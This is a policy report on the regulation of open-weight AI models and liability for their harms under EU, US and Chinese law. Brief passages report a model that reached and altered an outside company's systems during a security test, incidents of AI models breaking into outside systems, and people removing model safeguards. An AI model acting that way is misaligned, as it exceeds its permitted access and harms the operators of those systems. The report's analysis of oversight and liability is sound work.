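DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed, published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues cite its warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards. Other researchers could use that information, but it came too late for anyone outside the company to question the release.

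A developer's nationality may matter as much as its funding. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* by Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI. Chinese rules also restrict how companies disclose software flaws. Zhipu published a list of flaws that its models had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville sees this as a sign that even a laboratory willing to disclose its findings depends on the government's permission.

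Non-profit developers publish a great deal about their methods, but mostly on models well below the frontier. EleutherAI's Biderman co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. Ai2 reports safety scores for its OLMo chat models, which mainly show whether a model refuses harmful requests before anyone has modified it. Neither organisation is known to have run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on a flagship model. By the framework's standards, this is reasonable for models so far behind the best. A non-profit that did reach the frontier would need donors willing to fund such tests as well as the training.

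## Legal duties on developers of open models

Most testing and disclosure before an open release is voluntary, but the law now requires some of it. The European Union regulates almost every general-purpose model and lifts some duties for open-source releases. California and New York regulate only developers that use more computing power than most open models have needed. The US government invites companies to submit models for testing, but in August 2026 it excluded open models. China mainly regulates the services through which the public uses a model.

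### What the EU's open-source exemption removes

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere, according to the scope article reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A training run of that size typically produces a model with about a billion parameters. Offering a download counts as placing a model on the market, so the Act covers Moonshot when it lets Europeans download Kimi.

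The Act calls the responsible organisation the provider, and its duties depend on the kind of model.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model that qualifies as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
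| A policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models support research and are transparent by nature. A typical open-weight release is only partly transparent. The published files show the model's architecture, but not how the developer trained and tested it, which the technical documentation would also cover. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but not the training data. An exempt developer can therefore withhold details of training and testing that a closed competitor must show the authorities on request.

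The legal duties fall on a model's provider, the organisation that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and releases it under its own name. Funding a model does not by itself make an organisation the provider. When a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, according to LexBlog. For OpenEuroLLM, that would probably be Charles University, not the EU programme that funds it. A government that commissioned a model and released it under its own name would have the duties itself.

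### How a licence can lose the exemption

Under the guidelines, a licence counts as open source only if it grants all four rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists terms that disqualify a licence, including bans on commercial use, limits on the number of users, and a duty to buy a commercial licence for certain uses. A developer may still ask for credit, require modified versions to carry the same licence, and verify who is downloading the model.

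Several of the strongest open-weight models fail this test: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open because of their terms for large resellers, and Llama 4 because of its user threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 and K2 Horizon pass because they use plain MIT or Apache licences. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 might also have passed, since it only required large companies to display the model's name. Moonshot therefore probably gave up its chance of an exemption when it began charging resellers.

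Moonshot probably did not give up much by forgoing the exemption. Without it, a Chinese start-up has to write two sets of documents and appoint a representative in Europe, which is a small burden compared with the share of revenue, up to 30 percent, that Moonshot reportedly asks of its partners. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it can license its models without asking for payment. The exemption is therefore easiest to get for developers with another source of income, although any model with systemic risk loses it whatever the licence.

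Ethical bans are harder to classify. The guidelines allow reasonable, proportionate and non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses, for example to protect public safety. BLOOM's ban on exploiting minors should qualify. Its ban on all medical advice seems too broad, especially since the Commission does not expect providers to use their intellectual property to restrict how people use a model.

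The definition excludes the non-commercial licence that the EU's own Large AI Grand Challenge offered its winners as an option. A winner that chose this licence would have met the funder's condition but would not have qualified for the exemption.

### Why the exemption ends with systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and its reach or its effects on health, safety or rights could be large. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

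Open models are not exempt from the extra duties, because these concern harm to others, which publishing the weights does not reduce. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Some of these duties fit open models badly. Published weights do not need protection against theft, and a developer without usage records may learn of an incident from news reports. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, deals with this by steering open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

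By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token of text for each parameter in use. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although it outperformed the Llama model on many tests.

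Computing power is thus an imperfect measure of danger, and it favours the efficient laboratories that lead in open models. The Commission can correct this by designating a model as posing systemic risk. But if it does so after the weights are released, the provider has to reduce the risks of a model it can no longer change. The same rule of thumb suggests that the EU's own open frontier model, which must have at least 400 billion parameters, would cross the threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for each token. The EU would then be supplying computing power for a model that it also has to supervise for systemic risk.

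Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach these duties up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open model can remove it only from its own download page.

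### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The new provider then has to document only its own changes and any new training data. The Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary businesses could build on existing models without much paperwork.

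Cursor says Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor's additional training seems to have used roughly three times as much computing as the original model's training, or nine times the limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in Europe, it is probably a provider under the guidelines. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records for a few hours is not a provider, because it uses far less computing than the limit.

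Under the guidelines on the EU's AI Act, someone who strips out a model's safeguards does not take on the Act's duties to test the model and reduce its risks, because removing them takes only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model. Those duties stay with the original developer, though other laws may punish the person for what happens next. The rule is based on how much computing a modification needs, and the most dangerous modifications can be among those that need the least. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

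### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to give organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The amendments, which came into force on 27 July, did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that they also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same provider as the underlying model. A chatbot that Mistral built on its own model would be an example.

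The change most relevant to open developers is a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse among the possible measures. Both measures shape the weights, so their effects are included when a developer publishes the model.

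Under the preamble, developers have to plan only for people getting round the safeguards "without significant technical modification", and any later corrections need only be reasonable given how they released the system. An open developer could argue that it would be unreasonable to expect it to fix downloaded copies. It is less clear whether a few hours of fine-tuning count as a significant modification. If they do, a developer could meet its duty with safeguards that a moderately skilled person can remove in an afternoon. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights with no application around it may not be one.

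### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. The law applies to open models but does not prohibit publishing weights, and its security requirement covers only "unreleased" weights.

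Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It imposes no duties on developers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Few open models are known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The largest Llama 3.1 model used less than 40 percent of that amount, and DeepSeek V3 would have needed about thirty times its actual training data to reach it. Newer models may have exceeded the threshold, but their developers seldom publish how much computation they used. The $500 million revenue test narrows the laws further. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba are far above it, while Zhipu and MiniMax reported revenue far below it when they went public. A start-up could therefore release a model as capable as Meta's with much lighter duties.

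Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It has no computing threshold, so it covers more developers of open models. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it with the frontier safety laws of California and New York among those that a proposed federal act would displace.

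### The executive order and the dispute of July 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a classified set of tests that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop for deciding which models to cover. The review was formally voluntary, but companies had reason to think that refusing might hurt them, because in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

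The order did not settle what to do about open models. In July, reports that officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models started a public dispute. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting such models. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 names.

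The signatories include almost every kind of organisation that takes part in an open release: chip makers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel), cloud companies (Amazon, Google, CoreWeave), developers (Mistral, Arcee, Poolside, Reflection), hosts (Hugging Face, Fireworks) and deploying businesses such as DoorDash. EleutherAI and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed. OpenAI joined over the weekend, days after the report of its warnings. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

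The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

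Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban. Amodei (2026) considers a ban on use by American businesses pointless as a safety measure, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to use a model for an attack. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from most universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

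The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, since both oppose a ban and the letter does not mention mandatory testing. They disagree about how much evidence to demand before a release. The signatories favour protections based on harm that has already happened, whereas Amodei wants developers to look for danger before they release a model. His view is stronger for models near the frontier, because by the time harm shows that a model is dangerous, it will be too late to withdraw it. But his approach depends on good tests, because a slow or unreliable review could hold back useful models without catching the dangerous ones.

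Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's best examples come from computer security, where a defender with a capable model can find and fix a flaw the same day. Amodei's examples come from biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but vaccines and other defences take years. Each argument could be right in its own field, which is a reason to test for each danger separately.

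Every party had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that chip sellers gain from every additional model, while free models undercut those that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to, and both companies were preparing to go public. Large companies could also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's own products. These interests do not refute any party's arguments, but they make statements against a party's own interest more believable. Examples are Anthropic's rejection of a ban that would have helped it and the admission that released weights are irretrievable, which came from companies that profit from releasing them. OpenAI signed even though it also sells closed models, so commercial interest did not predict every position.

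*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible. The firm warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Like Amodei, it would base regulation on a model's capability and risk rather than on whether the model is open.

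### Leaving open models out of federal testing

On 4 August, White House staff showed companies the testing framework that the June order required. It defined a covered model as closed-source, highly capable and a risk to national security, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. The White House did not publish the document, and the people who described it to Axios said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

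MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. The timing is consistent with this, since Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). But there was also a practical reason. The framework relied on cooperation from developers, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This explains the exclusion of Chinese models better than that of Meta's or Nvidia's.

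MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on open models as a category but sees no reason to exempt them from review. His best example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that publishing the newer model should not excuse Meta from the testing that its closed predecessor needed.

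One objection to MacCarthy's proposal is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model can still close a user's account. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss would be a better answer, since a similar review would not depend on the safeguards staying in place.

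Another objection is that a government cannot enforce a ban on a model that fails its review, since copies spread in minutes. MacCarthy compares this to saying that gun laws are useless because criminals ignore them. He notes that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This argument is persuasive for the largest models, which few people could run without a cloud company, but much less so for a smaller model with hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3 Flash. MacCarthy accepts that users and companies abroad are the hardest problem and hopes to solve it through cooperation with China. To gain leverage in those talks, he would let only models that meet American safety rules into the US market.

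Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level abilities. That would have been close to Amodei's proposal, except that testing would have stayed voluntary. Public reports establish the plan but not whether the administration carried it out, and the framework's secrecy makes this hard to check.

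### The company accord and the bills in Congress

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a separate accord on 29 September. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

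The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said it might make sense to turn the measures into law later (NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, by which time the board committees should have met (CNA, 2026).

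Published descriptions of the accord mention no exception for open models, so it could be the first federal arrangement to put Meta's and Nvidia's open models under outside audit. The auditor would check the company's controls, but reports do not mention a power to stop a release. At Meta, a board committee would also supervise a chief executive who controls a majority of shareholder votes. The accord does not cover the developers of many leading open models. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Amazon, Arcee and Ai2 did not sign.

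Binding federal rules depend on Congress, which had passed none by the start of December. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Saxena, it would require companies that train frontier models to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The act grew out of a June draft, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes as placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A threshold like this would cover Meta and Nvidia but leave out most open-model start-ups. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack, and it set fines of up to $1 million per violation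 per day.

The original bill would have replaced state frontier laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican partner on the bill has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the stricter version has better prospects in the new Congress. The state laws remain in force until a bill passes.

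Another pending bill would require developers to disclose information about their models but would exempt fully open-source ones, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026). If "fully open-source" meant publishing the training data as well as the weights, Ai2 would qualify for the exemption but Moonshot would not. That would fit the argument from transparency better than the EU's exemption does.

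The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would mostly promote open models. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced it in late August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps businesses from using American open models and to coordinate with the companies that make them, according to Evans's office (*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, data leaks and help with weapons, and publish the results.

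The sponsor's summary lists no testing duty for American developers. A public comparison could still influence buyers, but the risk assessment covers only foreign models, even though American models can be dangerous too. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

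### China's rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that the rules concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights and pay less attention to unexpected abilities in advanced models. The rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public there. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities.

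A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes the assessment. The document became a national standard in 2025. Companies check samples of their training data for illegal material and test the model with banks of questions. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model that is good at attacking software can still pass these tests.

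DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run chatbots for the Chinese public, so China's rules reach their models through those services. The rules have much less effect on the published weights. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on someone else's open model has to meet the requirements itself, but someone who downloads the same model in Germany has no duties under them. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text and images, but a person running the weights at home can leave the labels off.

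The government's October 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious software could go further than these rules, because it covers what a model can do as well as what it says. If officials treated uploading weights to Hugging Face as an export, they could stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model that is legal to use in China. No American or European rule yet lets a government block an open release specifically because of the model's hacking ability.

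## Who is liable when an open model causes harm

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking the rules, but the fine does not compensate people harmed by the model. To get compensation, they have to find someone to sue, prove their case and hope the defendant can pay.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft instructions for patients. A small software firm downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on medical notes and sold the result to the clinic. The tool writes milligrams where the doctor meant micrograms, making the dose a thousand times too large. Nobody at the clinic notices, and a patient takes it. The patient could sue the clinic, the firm or the model's developer, and might also ask whether whoever funded the model's development is liable.

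### Proving that somebody was careless

The most general claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts consider how foreseeable and serious the harm was and how much effort a precaution would have taken, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. As Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and those activities include releasing a model. The patient can therefore sue a developer they have no contract with.

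The clinic is the easiest to hold liable, because a doctor who passes on a dosage without checking it has plainly been careless. The firm should have tested a medical tool for dosage errors. The case against the developer is harder to make. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of American law, explains that showing a developer skipped a safety test is not enough. The patient also has to show that the test would have led the developer to find the confusion over units and either fix it or hold the model back.

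The firm's fine-tuning and the clinic's carelessness also came between the release and the overdose. Lawyers call these intervening acts, and an unforeseeable one can free the developer from liability. Fine-tuning is foreseeable, since developers publish weights partly so that others can do it. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. The developer would have a better argument that the clinic's carelessness was unforeseeable, especially if the developer had warned against medical use.

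American courts sometimes require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. For example, if a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, a court may presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency in AI cases. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks causation will be a serious obstacle and favors holding developers liable without proof of fault.

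### The EU's new product liability rules

A product liability claim does not require proof of carelessness. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

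The Directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not cover mere information, such as e-books or source code. Model weights seem to be more than information, because the system uses them to compute its output. A developer might still argue otherwise, and no court has had a chance to decide the question.

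Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, loss of private data, or damage to property that they do not use purely for work. The patient qualifies, but someone whom a model unfairly rejected for a job does not, because the Directive leaves discrimination to other laws.

Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. With an open model, the patient's experts can run their own tests on the weights, so disclosure matters most for the training data and the developer's internal test results.

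The developer's best argument may be that nobody is entitled to expect safe dosages from a general-purpose model. A court would look at how the developer presented the model and which uses were reasonably foreseeable. A warning would help, but under the Directive's preamble it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The firm could not make the developer's argument, because it sold its version for medical use.

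### When and where the rules apply

The rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording was "after" that date but was later corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).) Models released earlier, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified version counts as a new product, so a firm that adapts Kimi in 2027 could be liable under the new rules while Moonshot remains under the old ones.

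Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and many have been slow. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Germany published its law on 27 October. It will let courts demand evidence from third parties such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sued only the small firm might therefore obtain the developer's test results, unless the developer could claim them as trade secrets. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, gives a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 for Sweden's law, three weeks after the directive's deadline. Ireland had not published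 a draft by 4 December, although its government still expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so patients in countries without a new law will have to rely on the old one for now.

Britain may follow the EU in making the suppliers of software and AI strictly liable for defects. Its Law Commission opened a consultation on this in October, but the final report is not due until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

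### Control, updates and modifications

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from something still within its control, such as a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. The Directive defines a manufacturer as having control if it consents to other people's changes or can supply updates.

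The developer of a closed model clearly has this control, but an open developer cannot install a corrected version on anyone's machine. The preamble covers a similar case, in which a manufacturer that supplies a security update is not liable for its absence if the product's owner does not install it. An open developer that promptly posts a fix should therefore not be liable when users fail to install it, while one that learns of a danger and posts nothing may be. If the model already confused the units when it was released, however, the developer would remain liable for that defect even if the firm had ignored a corrected version.

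A manufacturer's control includes consent to substantial modifications by others, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify the model. A literal reading of the definition could therefore make a developer liable for versions it has never seen. Under the preamble, however, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. An open licence goes further because it expressly gives permission, but courts will probably look for consent to a particular change.

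Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Turning a general chatbot into a dosage tool probably qualifies. Unlike the AI Act's guidelines for people who modify general-purpose models, the Directive sets no computing threshold, so even brief fine-tuning could be enough.

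The firm might try to prove that the defect lay in a part of the model it had not changed. This would be hard if its fine-tuning had altered all the weights, but easier if it had used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The defence would probably fail anyway, because the firm sold a finished product, and the manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defective components it built in.

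### The same injury with three developers

Suppose the released model already confused the units and the new rules apply. The small firm is liable regardless of who made the model. The patient's claim against the developer depends mainly on whether the developer supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity.

If the developer is a volunteer non-profit, as EleutherAI was in its early years, the patient normally has no product liability claim against it. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, even if it is uploaded to a public repository, so the firm is liable for the volunteers' mistake. A non-profit could lose this exemption by charging for the model or by collecting users' personal data in return. Public funding does not automatically exempt a developer, because the preamble treats products made for a publicly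 funded service as commercial.

A chip company such as Nvidia also gives its model away, but the Directive covers free products if they are supplied commercially, and its preamble gives sponsoring campaigns as an example. The patient would argue that Nvidia releases Nemotron to sell chips. Nvidia could reply that the preamble's examples of commercial open-source software involve a price or personal data, and that it asked for neither. The patient seems to have the better argument, since a free model that promotes the company's main product is much like a product given away in a sponsoring campaign. If the court agreed, the patient could claim the full amount from either Nvidia or the firm, and Nvidia would be able to pay it.

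The start-up that publishes weights and sells access to the same model is the clearest case. It is probably liable even if the firm downloaded the weights for free, because the free copy advertised the paid service. However, the patient may collect little from a judgment against it. Zhipu and MiniMax were both losing large sums when they listed, and a Chinese company may have no assets in Europe. The patient could instead sue an importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. But a developer that qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption does not have to appoint a representative, so there may be nobody in Europe to sue.

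Hosting platforms are unlikely to fill this gap. Under the Directive, when the patient cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable only if it fails to name one, or to name its own supplier, within a month. Hugging Face could probably protect itself by naming whoever uploaded the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a broader rule when it lists hosting platforms and cloud providers among the businesses that would face liability as commercial distributors.

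A patient hurt by the volunteers' model could still sue them for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough. Italy has acted alone, and since 30 September people harmed by an AI system there have been able to obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly from the defendant's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

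### American law

In the United States, negligence is the only claim that clearly applies to AI developers. State courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida held that a Character.AI chatbot was a product. Even if other courts agree, product liability covers only products sold or distributed commercially.

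Ramakrishnan considers a teenager who downloads an open model that then encourages self-harm. Product liability arguably applies if the developer released the model for commercial advantage, such as raising demand for another of its products, and almost certainly does not apply otherwise. A developer's business model therefore matters much as it does in Europe.

| Developer | EU product liability | US product liability, if models are products | Negligence | Ability to pay |
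|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer non-profit | Normally exempt | Almost certainly not | Possible | Low |
| Chip company | Probable | Arguable | Possible | High |
| Start-up selling access | Very probable | Probable | Possible | Uncertain |

American courts could still exempt open developers from negligence liability on policy grounds. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) opposes special treatment and compares donated code to donated food and blood. At common law, giving food away did not reduce a donor's liability for contamination, and legislatures later gave donors only limited protection. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) argues that the assumed immunity of open developers comes from an old, discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* instead proposes exempting non-commercial, fully open-source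 AI to encourage its development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

Choi's argument is persuasive from the patient's point of view, because the overdose is just as harmful when the model was free. But volunteers with no income or insurance might stop publishing if one lawsuit could ruin them. Wu's exemption would at least be narrow, since it would not protect Nvidia or Moonshot and would cover very few models near the frontier.

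Licence disclaimers protect developers less than they seem to. The MIT and Apache licences both disclaim liability for damage, but the patient never accepted either of them. In the EU, the Directive prevents contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability towards an injured person. A disclaimer matters more between businesses. If the small firm compensates the patient, it may be unable to recover the money from the developer, even if the developer caused the defect, because it agreed not to seek it. The Directive expressly allows such agreements when the maker of the faulty software is itself a small company.

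Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into these rules than a dosage error. Suppose a criminal strips out a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. Most American courts would ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen this, and the answer may vary by state. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Criminals don't need to steal a dangerous model that its developer has published, which strengthens the case for a similar duty. But anthrax has few legitimate users, and a court might give weight to the model's legitimate uses. European product liability law would probably help the hospital's patients even less, because the directive's preamble defines foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour.

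Congress is considering the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. California has already passed AB 316, which stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Under that law, the small firm could not blame the model itself, but could still blame the developer.

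### Lawsuits over released weights and against funders

The first wave of American lawsuits concerns services that companies ran themselves. Ramakrishnan lists cases against Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, none of which involves a downloaded model. California's case against OpenAI, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as a test of whether existing law can deal with breaches by AI agents, also concerns agents the company operated. No lawsuit against a developer over weights it released is widely known, though one may exist. Many victims would struggle to find out which model was involved.

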